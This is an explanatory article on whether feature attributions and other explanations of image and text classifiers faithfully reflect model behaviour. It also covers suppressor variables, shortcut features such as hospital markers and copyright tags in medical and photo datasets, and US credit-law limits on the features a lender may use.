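# When a faithful explanation shows a model using features that people consider irrelevant

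## Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, describe a chest X-ray model that classified a scan as abnormal because of a hospital marker in the image. When they erased the marker, the output changed to normal. They had planted the marker themselves as an experiment, but other models, including some for detecting COVID-19, have picked up similar cues from ordinary hospital data. A radiologist would call such a marker irrelevant to the diagnosis. When an accurate explanation shows a model relying on something that people consider irrelevant, the model may be defective, people may be mistaken about what matters for the task, or both or neither may be true.

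A classifier is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each of several labels. Developers start with a function that contains many adjustable numbers and give it examples with their correct labels. An algorithm, not a person, then changes the numbers step by step to raise the scores of the correct labels. Training adjusts the function only to predict labels better, so the finished function can use any property of the inputs that helps. A feature is any measurable property that the model can respond to, whether or not people have a word for it. The outline of a lung, the hospital marker and a texture too faint to see are all features.

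### What explanations report

An attribution assigns each part or feature of the input a share of the model's output. For an image, it is usually a heat map. Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, while occlusion covers part of the image and records the drop in the score. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input, then reports the linear model's weights. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the output when a feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

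A counterfactual image is a version of the input altered just enough to change the output. Hasić and colleagues use an image generator to propose edits, score each edit with the classifier, and keep those that change the predicted label. The difference between the original image and the edited one is enough to change the label.

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers (the activations) into the next. A circuit-level account traces which activations carry which information from the input to the output.

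### Faithfulness and plausibility

Any of these explanations can be wrong about the model, and a wrong one can look more convincing than a right one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people.

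A model with two features is enough to pull the two apart. Let x₁ be the area of cloudy lung tissue in square centimetres, let x₂ be 1 if the scan carries the hospital marker and 0 if it does not, and let the score for "abnormal" be

f = 0.1·x₁ + 3·x₂

A patient with 10 square centimetres of cloudy tissue and a marker on the scan gets a score of 1 + 3 = 4. The faithful attribution gives 1 to the tissue and 3 to the marker, and a radiologist will find it absurd. A second attribution, which is plausible but false, gives 3 to the tissue and 1 to the marker. Both add up to 4, so checking the total does not distinguish them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this check among several inequivalent measures of faithfulness. Erasing the marker does distinguish them, because the score falls to 1, whereas the second attribution implies that it would fall to 3.

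If training had instead produced the weights 0.3 and 1, this patient's score would still be 4, but the plausible attribution would be the faithful one. A reader cannot tell which model is in use by looking at either explanation.

For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human opinion from tests of faithfulness. A person who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would misrepresent how the model reached its answers. Unfaithful explanations can also hide a model's reliance on race or gender, as in the experiments on credit, college admission and reoffending that Lyu,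 Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) cite in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*.

Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. Even a correct highlight of the words a model used can mislead. Their 2021 paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examines models that first select some words of a text and then classify the text from those words alone, so the selection is faithful by construction. A separate classifier that received only the positions of the selected words predicted one such model's choice of news topic 35% of the time, against 25% by chance. Knowing which words a model received therefore leaves open how it used them, although this result does not prove that the model used the positions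 as a code.

### Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Erasing the marker is one case of the usual test, which is to change the feature that the explanation singles out, leave everything else alone, and measure the change in the output. The tester can remove the feature, swap it for another patient's, or alter it by degrees. Two versions of the test are comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the score when the highlighted features are removed, and sufficiency, which is the drop when only those features are kept. A small sufficiency value is good.

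Testing whether an explanation is faithful is harder than it looks in the linear model. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give the example of a model that computes an OR, outputting "abnormal" if either of two cues is present. When both are present, removing one doesn't change the output, so the test wrongly counts that cue as useless. An explanation that names only the first cue then has perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two criteria and a third, which compares predicted with observed changes in the score, can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. They conclude that an auditor has to justify the choice of criterion by the explanation's purpose.

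"Removing" a feature also means putting something in its place. Suppose a patient has 40 square centimetres of cloudy tissue, which adds 4 points to the score, and a marker, which adds 3. If each feature is set to zero in turn, the tissue is more important, because the score drops by 4 points rather than 3. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each feature reverses the order, because the score then changes by at most 0.1 for the tissue and by up to 3 for the marker. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, the choice of replacement determines which attribution method ranks best. They also compared more than 15 methods on a standard image network, using over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking again changed with the replacement. Replacements that removed more information also tended to produce images unlike anything in the training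 data, so part of the drop in score may be due to how unusual the images were.

A high score can even come from a computation that the network did not use on the original image. In an insertion test, the tester starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in order of their attributed importance. The faster the label's score rises, the higher the explanation's insertion score. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) built heat maps by optimising the insertion score directly, and the maps beat every established method. They then disabled the internal channels that had supported the network's original prediction. On one network, the optimised maps kept 82% of their insertion score, while the other methods kept between 38% and 46%. The highlighted pixels did control the output, but largely through a different computation. The same optimisation, started from entirely black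 images, produced the requested label in 93% to 100% of cases across six networks.

Retraining the model on the altered images makes them familiar to it but creates other problems. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), deleted the 90% of pixels that an explanation ranked highest and trained again. All three attribution methods they tried scored worse than random deletion. They trace this mainly to pixels with strongly negative attributions, which count as evidence against the label. Those pixels remain after the deletion and still show the outline of the object, so the new model learns from them. When they instead kept the top-ranked pixels and deleted the rest, the rankings matched theory. Their argument for this second test is partly circular, because they treat agreement with theory as evidence that the test works. A retrained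 model is also a different model from the one under audit.

A hospital marker is a comparatively easy case for all these tests, because an auditor can erase it or paste it onto other scans and still have a realistic X-ray. A faint texture that runs through the whole image cannot be removed as cleanly.

### Planted features

The other way to check an explanation method is to test it where the right answer is known in advance. Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of easily confused bird species, paired the species, and reassigned the labels by coin flip, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the label. They then applied one of five changes to the images with a positive label: a watermark, blurring, a brightness shift, a hue shift, or pixel noise. A model that scores well above 50% on such data must be using the change.

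They trained 100 models, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those models, a faithful heat map should place nearly all of its attribution inside the altered region. None of the five methods they tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have placed 40% there. SHAP found large watermarks more readily than small ones, although people most need help finding the cues they would not notice themselves.

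The result for text was worse. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only have done by using the articles. Many researchers had treated attention weights, the internal numbers by which such a network weighs each word, as explanations. But articles received only 8.6% of the total attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Select-then-classify models picked out the articles almost perfectly in most runs on the same data, so the failure is specific to particular explanation methods.

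More recent methods have not closed the gap. In the experiment with the hospital marker, the classifier followed the marker against contrary evidence in 97% of the relevant cases. Hasić and colleagues measured how much each explanation overlapped with the marker, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Five attribution methods scored between 0.00 and 0.15, while the researchers' own counterfactual edits scored 0.84. There were at most ten marked scans, but the difference is large.

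Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen method before any real audit by planting a known feature, training a model that has to use it, and checking whether the method finds it. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a planted watermark is a single strong cue with a sharp border. A method that finds it may still miss a weak cue spread over the image, or one that the model combines with others.

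### Information present and information used

To explain a network at the circuit level, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but as Lyu and colleagues put it, "what is known" does not imply "what is used", so the output may not depend on that information.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared what probes could read from a network's activations with what affected its answers. They trained the network to count shapes in an image. It keeps a separate set of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the token of a single shape with over 90% accuracy. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced that token with its counterpart from an image with a different count, the network's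 answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but the same replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2. The study used only one network and an artificial task, though the pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

The distinction matters most where the information is sensitive. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) covers about 230,000 chest X-rays and six general-purpose models. Probes recovered the patient's sex with a score of 0.942 and race with 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Subtracting sex from the activations lowered performance on ten diagnostic findings by less than 0.001 on the same scale, and subtracting race lowered it by 0.0015. Probes recovered heart failure less well, at 0.774, but subtracting it had the largest effect, 0.018. Finding that a model encodes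 race therefore does not show that its diagnoses depend on race. However, the models may still use race in nonlinear ways, which the subtraction does not test, and the gaps in performance between racial groups were at least 30 times larger than the effect of removing race.

### When the explanation is the error

An attribution can also point to a feature that the model never learned to use. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on clean data, then added a new feature to the test inputs that tracked the model's output. For images, this feature was a bright pixel in the top-left corner. They tried four attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, and several shifted attribution towards that pixel.

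Training had given the model no reason to use the pixel, so an auditor who saw such a heat map would reasonably but mistakenly suspect a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but fails where the model is meant to work. A network can still respond somewhat to an input that was absent from its training data, and the heat map doesn't settle how much. The auditor can find out by darkening the pixel and running the model again. If the output doesn't change, and no second cue is compensating for the first, the problem is in the explanation, and there is no reason yet to question the model or human judgement. It is worth asking whether people were right to call the feature irrelevant only if the output changes with the feature.

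## What people mean when they call a feature irrelevant

A radiologist who calls the hospital marker irrelevant could mean that it has nothing to do with the lungs, that a model relying on it will fail at other hospitals, that no doctor would look at it, or that it will harm patients. All four are true of the marker, so the radiologist doesn't need to specify which. For other features, only some of these complaints are true, and people who use the word "irrelevant" can disagree without noticing.

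### Five standards for a good feature

Statisticians use the term "spurious" for one kind of irrelevance, a correlation in which neither variable causes the other and which comes from chance or from a third variable that affects both. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, asked whether machine-learning researchers use the word this way. They collected 713 papers matching the search terms "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut". They kept the 49 relevant papers from a random sample of 200, added 16 from the bibliographies, and developed categories by reading these 65 closely. They then applied the categories to the 222 relevant papers among the remaining 513, for a total of 287.

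Only 12 of the 287 papers relied on a causal definition. The others judged a correlation by what it does in practice, and Bell and Wang sort these judgements into four "frames".

| Frame | Models should use only correlations that... | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | bear on the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | cause no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
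| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition | reflect cause and effect | 12 | 4% |

Many papers use more than one frame, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The papers come from a field where researchers already worry about spurious correlations, and doctors or loan applicants may well use the four frames in different proportions. The readers found no fifth frame in the second round, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because by then they were working from a fixed list.

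The causal definition is the strictest of the five, and it rules out some useful features. For example, the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, but tides and moonlight don't affect each other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. A model could still predict tides from moonlight reasonably well, and would continue to do so as long as the moon's orbit didn't change.

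Researchers who care about generalizability would accept moonlight as a feature, but they have difficulty saying where a correlation has to hold. Every correlation fails under some imaginable distribution of data, so requiring correlations to hold everywhere would make all of them spurious. Researchers therefore have to choose which distributions count, and Bell and Wang find that they rarely state their choice. Some ask for robustness to "natural" shifts, but that could mean photographs from another city or from another continent, and a correlation that holds across cities may not hold across continents.

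Relevance depends on how the task is defined. In ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, one picture labeled "tench", a freshwater fish, shows a person posing with a tench they have caught. ImageNet has no label for "angler", so only the pixels of the fish count as relevant. If that label were added, the person would become relevant too. Researchers have also called flowers spurious for recognizing insects because a flower is not part of an insect. But a naturalist with a blurred photograph might look at the plant to narrow down the species, so a feature can meet the standard for human-likeness without meeting the one for relevance.

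The human-likeness standard assumes we know how people do the task. Most psychological research uses participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and some findings about visual perception change substantially when researchers repeat the tests elsewhere. Some researchers also want the model to reach its answer by the same mechanism as a person. A digital computer cannot match a brain neuron by neuron, so the comparison has to be between larger steps of reasoning, and there is no agreed list of the steps people use. Bell and Wang also point out that human-likeness conflicts with the common aim of doing better than people. If a diagnostic model may use only what a radiologist would use, it can't find anything that radiologists systematically miss.

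A real, stable correlation can still cause harm. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups predict that a comment is toxic. A moderation system that uses this correlation will also flag harmless comments in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, 95% of the pictures of blond people show women, and models trained to recognize hair colour tend to use gender. By contrast, a mistake about a celebrity's hair colour is unlikely to hurt anyone much, but researchers treat this as a standard example of a spurious correlation because gender is a sensitive attribute.

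Bell and Wang conclude that whether a feature is spurious usually depends on someone's expectations as well as on the data. This seems right about the four frames, but not every judgement of irrelevance is a matter of taste. Once a hospital has said where it will use a model, whether a feature still predicts disease there is a factual question. The hospital has to decide for itself which places and which harms count.

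### A feature that carries no information by itself

Calling a feature irrelevant requires such a decision even when the feature is statistically independent of what the model predicts. Such a feature carries no information about the target by itself, but a good model may still have a use for it, as the example of a kitchen scale shows.

Suppose we want to know the weight s of some jam in a jar. The scale gives x₁ = s + d, where d is the weight of the jar. We also have a reading of the same jar when it was empty, x₂ = d. The weights of jam and jar are independent of each other, and the jars vary more than the jam does: s has a variance of 1 and d has a variance of 4. The share of the variance of s that x₁ explains by itself is

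cov(s, x₁)² / (var(s) · var(x₁)) = 1² / (1 · 5) = 20%

The empty jar's weight explains 0% by itself, because it is unrelated to the amount of jam. But x₁ − x₂ = s exactly, so the two readings together explain 100%. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, which improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

The model f = x₁ − x₂ subtracts the weight of an empty jar from the weight of the full jar, with each weight measured as a difference from its average. For a jar that is 3 units heavier than average and holds 1 unit more jam than average, x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and the output is 1. The usual form of SHAP gives +4 to the full weight and −3 to the empty weight. If the weights are normally distributed, the empty weight will receive about 47% of the total absolute attribution over many such jars. An auditor who knows that x₂ is uncorrelated with the target may suspect that the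 model or the explanation is broken.

Both the model and the attribution work correctly. If we replace x₂ with the weight of some other jar, the model's average squared error rises from 0 to 8, whereas always guessing the average amount of jam would give an error of only 1. The model therefore depends heavily on x₂, as the attribution shows.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues use an example with the same structure to argue that people routinely misread attributions. They say an explanation method has the "statistical association property" if any feature it gives significant credit is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations all lack this property, although for Shapley values the result can depend on how one defines removing a feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data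 with suppressor variables* (2021) benchmarked explanation methods on data with known answers and found that many popular ones performed poorly when the data contained suppressors.

The suppressor can even look like the most important feature. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two features share correlated noise, but only the first contains the signal. In the best linear model, the ratio of the second feature's weight to the first's is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations in the two features. If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise's standard deviation is three times as large in the first feature, the ratio is −2.4. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) warns that a reader could take such a weight to mean that the uninformative feature is twice as important as the informative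 one.

Faithfulness tests do not catch the problem, because removing a suppressor does make the model worse. "The model uses this feature" can mean two things. If we move the jam into a heavier jar, both readings rise by the same amount and the output stays the same, so in one sense the model does not use the jar's weight. If we keep the same jar but falsify the second reading, the output changes, so in another sense it does. Attribution methods and erasure tests check for the second sense, because they edit one input while holding the others fixed. People often misread the result as showing how the output would change with a different jar.

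An explanation that ignores suppressors can mislead developers about which inputs a model uses. Haufe and colleagues favour a method called Pattern, which measures how each feature varies with the model's output. In the jam example, it gives 1 to the full jar and 0 to the empty one. This correctly identifies which reading carries information about the jam, but it describes the model's calculation poorly. If a developer dropped x₂ because of its zero, the error would rise from 0 to 4, or to 0.8 after retraining the model on x₁ alone. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs a list of everything the model uses, while a regulator needs to know what each input is doing there. Their complaint is that current methods supply the list and users mistake it for an account of the roles. The attribution in the jam example is therefore faithful, but people draw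 the wrong inference from it.

Everyone knows how a scale works, so nobody would call the weight of the empty jar irrelevant. The mechanism is less familiar in medicine. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model that knows the patient's age can tell whether a reading is high for that patient. A doctor who correctly believes that age has no bearing on the disease could therefore still be wrong to want it removed from the model. Lighting or weather can help a model interpret a photograph in the same way.

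A suppressor can still cause errors. If a second kitchen weighs its empty jars on a badly calibrated scale, subtracting their weight will introduce an error instead of removing one. An auditor still has to check that the relation between the two features holds where people will use the model. But a lack of correlation with the target is not, by itself, a reason to remove a feature.

### Rules that people can follow but cannot make sense of

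When experts look at an explanation, they ask whether the feature makes sense to them and seldom work through variances. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) examine how much weight this reaction deserves. They begin by separating two complaints that people often treat as one.

A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work through them. Someone who understands a model should at least be able to predict in their head how its output will change with its inputs. This is easy when there are two or three inputs and the output rises steadily with each. It becomes hard when the effect of an input reverses or jumps, and harder still when hundreds of inputs interact.

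A model is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but cannot see why those rules should work. Suppose a lender's formula deducts points for owning an old car. Anyone can apply the rule, but people have to guess what the car has to do with repaying a loan. A better description of the model fixes inscrutability, which is the difficulty of following the rules, but it doesn't help a borrower who already understands the rule about the car and wants to know why it exists.

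Selbst and Barocas use "nonintuitive" for relationships that people cannot reason about intuitively. They chose it over "unintuitive", which to them suggests a result that people did not expect but can easily understand once someone explains it. By their definition, the hospital marker is not nonintuitive, because once we know that hospitals mark their scans and that some hospitals see sicker patients, we can see both why the marker predicts disease and why a model should not use it. So when experts call a feature irrelevant, they may mean that they can see why using it is a mistake, or that they can't see why it would work. The first is evidence against the model, but the second may only reflect the limits of the expert's understanding.

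According to Selbst and Barocas, people usually miss this difference because they move intuitively from a description of the model to a verdict on it. Their main example is a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues examined, which predicted complications from pneumonia and associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came to hospital earlier and received faster treatment. Doctors could see at once that it would be dangerous to treat asthma as a sign of safety. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead, most doctors would have had no explanation that supported the rule or counted against it, but it would be wrong to dismiss the finding for that reason alone.

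Even when a story is available, it may be worth little. In another well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier of wolves and huskies relied mainly on snow in the background. The usual explanation is that photographers are more likely to find wolves in the snow. Selbst and Barocas both remembered the case while writing their article but disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and they would have found the story equally convincing either way.

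When intuition doesn't settle whether a feature is relevant, people fall back on a default rule. Caruana and colleagues wanted experts to remove obviously wrong relationships, which leaves the merely strange ones in place. Some legal scholars prefer the opposite default. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine an employer whose model uses musical taste, which correlates with both job performance and membership in a protected group. If the employer can't explain the link to performance, Grimmelmann and Westreich would presume that the model is using musical taste as a proxy for group membership. Selbst and Barocas reply that some unknown trait might influence both musical taste and performance. Pauline Kim discusses a real finding of this sort, that employees who install their own web browser stay longer in their jobs. Kim would make it illegal to use such a correlation if it disadvantages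 a protected group and nobody can give a substantive reason for it.

Either default can be justified, but the justification depends on which error is worse, not on intuition, and the worse error differs between choosing an advertisement and refusing someone a job. The strict default, which requires every feature to make sense, will exclude some models that work, because a model can predict job performance well as a whole even if none of its features has an obvious connection with the job.

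Selbst and Barocas see a role for intuition, because people know a great deal that is absent from the training data and can suggest competing explanations for an odd result. They reject it as the only test because it can lead people to reject valid models that are unfamiliar and accept false ones that fit what they already believe. Intuition also fails where it would be most useful, since machine learning is valuable largely for finding patterns that people would not think of.

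They propose to judge models partly by records of what the developers were trying to achieve, which constraints they worked under and which alternatives they rejected. In the pneumonia case, a note that doctors had already given the riskiest patients extra care would have exposed the problem without anyone having to notice the asthma rule. Such records help less in the web browser case. They can show that the developers were careful, but testing whether browser choice will predict anything about next year's employees requires next year's data.

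### Features that predict well but are off limits

There are features that a model should not use even though they predict accurately, hold up in new places and make sense to everyone. US credit law has listed such features for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. Regulation B, which implements the act, also prohibits lenders from using statistics about childbearing to estimate whether an applicant's income will fall. Those statistics may well be accurate, but the objection is that it is unfair to refuse a woman a loan because of what other women have done.

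The treatment of age shows that these rules have little to do with prediction. According to the current examination manual of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, a lender with a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, 2026). But age may only raise an elderly applicant's score, not lower it, whatever the data show.

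Proxies are harder to deal with, because a lender that never asks about race may still use something that correlates with it. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. Until this year, Regulation B recognized an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its results. CFPB (2026) changed this in a rule published in April, and the regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover unintended effects. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the change, says it took effect on 21 July 2026 and notes a lawsuit in the District of Columbia that seeks to overturn it. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced a second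 suit, which followed in Massachusetts on 29 October. If the rule survives, Regulation B will permit some features that it might have penalized before the change, even when the borrowers, data and models are the same.

The duty to give reasons for a refusal has changed much less. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons or explain the right to ask for them. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must disclose the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

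The law requires that an explanation be faithful, but not that it be plausible. This protects applicants from reassuring but false reasons. It also leaves them, as Selbst and Barocas would predict, with an accurate description of a rule but no way to judge whether the rule is good.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on how this duty applies to AI, one about complex algorithms and one about AI models and the agency's sample forms, as CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The duty did not lapse with the circulars, because it comes from the act and the regulation. The July 2026 examination manual still includes it, and the version of the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* that took effect that month still contains the notification section.

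Even a faithful explanation that names a forbidden feature can be hard to interpret, because the feature may be a suppressor. The jam example can be relabeled so that s is an applicant's true ability, x₁ is the score on a biased test, and d is the number of points the test adds or takes away because of the applicant's group. The employer knows d and records it as x₂. The model x₁ − x₂ uses group membership to undo the bias, and its output is unrelated to the group. Removing x₂ and retraining makes the decisions depend more on group membership, because the model then has only the biased score, and group differences account for 80% of the variance in its output.

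This works so neatly only because ability and group are independent in the example. If past discrimination has made group membership predict the target in the training data, a model may instead mark people down for belonging to the group. The attribution shows a large weight on a protected attribute in both cases, so Haufe and colleagues argue that an auditor who finds such a weight still has to find out whether the model is correcting a biased score or marking people down. The answer affects whether the model treats people fairly, but not necessarily whether it is legal, because a lender that used race to correct a biased score would still be considering race.

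In medical imaging, a forbidden feature may be one that people neither gave the model nor can see in the image. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) describes networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, although radiologists cannot read race from an X-ray. Obvious proxies did not account for the result, since body mass index alone scored 0.55 and the patients' diagnoses scored 0.61. The networks could still recognize race after the researchers filtered out much of the fine or the coarse detail in the images.

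Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays partly explains how networks recognize race. In two widely used datasets, technical settings affected the networks' predictions of race, partly because the settings differed between groups of patients in the original data. Correcting for those differences also narrowed a gap between racial groups in how often a diagnostic model missed disease. The settings do not explain everything that the networks pick up, and, as with the probes, a network that can recognize race need not use it in a diagnosis. But a forbidden feature can enter a diagnosis through an ordinary image setting, which a radiologist looking at a heat map would have no reason to connect with race.

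## Shortcut features in medical imaging and elsewhere

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading the faces of the people who asked the questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans could not answer when he could not see a face. His correct answers alone would never have exposed this, because he could see a face whenever he gave them, so Pfungst had to remove the cue and test whether Hans could still answer. Researchers have since run the same kind of test on classifiers, and several times a model's use of a seemingly irrelevant feature turned out to be a real defect.

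### Copyright tags on photographs of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarizes the statistics of small image patches. Both recognized horses very well.

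To explain them, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit divides the share it has received among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j, and Rⱼ is unit j's share of the original score. The shares in each layer add up to that score, so every pixel ends up with a part of it.

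The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps highlighted a tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the classifier's score for "horse" dropped significantly, while the network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The heat maps had therefore correctly shown that the classifier used the tag, even though the tag is irrelevant to whether a picture contains a horse.

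Finding the tag this way required someone to look at the right heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search with a method called SpRAy, which computes a heat map for every picture and groups the heat maps by similarity. It estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the pairwise similarities. If the groups had nothing in common, the matrix would have exactly one zero eigenvalue per group, so the number of small eigenvalues before a large gap suggests how many distinct strategies the model uses. For horses, SpRAy found four strategies, based on these features: the horse and rider, the tag on upright pictures, the tag on wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. A person still has to decide which of these are acceptable, and the hurdles raise the same question as the flowers in photographs of insects.

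SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had added padding to the edges of the photographs. On pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this shortcut.

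### How pooled hospital data produce a shortcut

The tag was an accident of one dataset, but the usual way of collecting medical data makes similar accidents likely. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network.

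Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and measured their performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it (0.5 is chance). They tested the models only on scans that had not been used in training.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested at Indiana |
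|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on data from both hospitals scores high on the pooled test, at 0.931, but within each hospital it does no better than the model trained there alone. Its advantage comes from comparing patients across hospitals, which can be done without information from their lungs.

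A short calculation shows how much the hospital alone is worth. Suppose a model gives every Mount Sinai scan the same high score and every NIH scan the same low one. Let p be the share of pneumonia scans that come from Mount Sinai, and q the share of the other scans that come from NIH. A random pair of scans, one with pneumonia and one without, is in the right order with probability pq. If both come from the same hospital, they tie, which counts as half. So

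AUC = pq + ½·[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = (p + q)/2

With these hospitals' pneumonia rates and test set sizes, p is about 0.92 and q about 0.80, so the predicted score is 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a model, and it scored 0.861.

A network can benefit from this only if it can tell where a scan came from, which is easy because each hospital's equipment, labels and image processing leave a trace in its images. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the scans from NIH and Mount Sinai. The odds of pneumonia were about 43 times higher for a Mount Sinai scan than for an NIH scan, so training on the pooled data rewards a model for giving higher pneumonia scores to scans that look like they came from Mount Sinai. This improves predictions on the pooled data and on the usual test set, which comes from the same hospitals. At a third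 hospital, the trace is missing or indicates different odds of pneumonia.

A model could learn both the trace and the disease, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that when several cues predict the label, neural networks tend to rely on the simple ones. A bright object in the corner of an image, for example, is easier to learn than a faint shadow on the lung.

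The best-known picture from the study by Zech and colleagues is a heat map that highlights a metal token, which technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. The heat map explains the network that identifies the hospital, so it shows that the token can help identify the hospital, not that the pneumonia models used it. Erasing the token would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided the NIH scans into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

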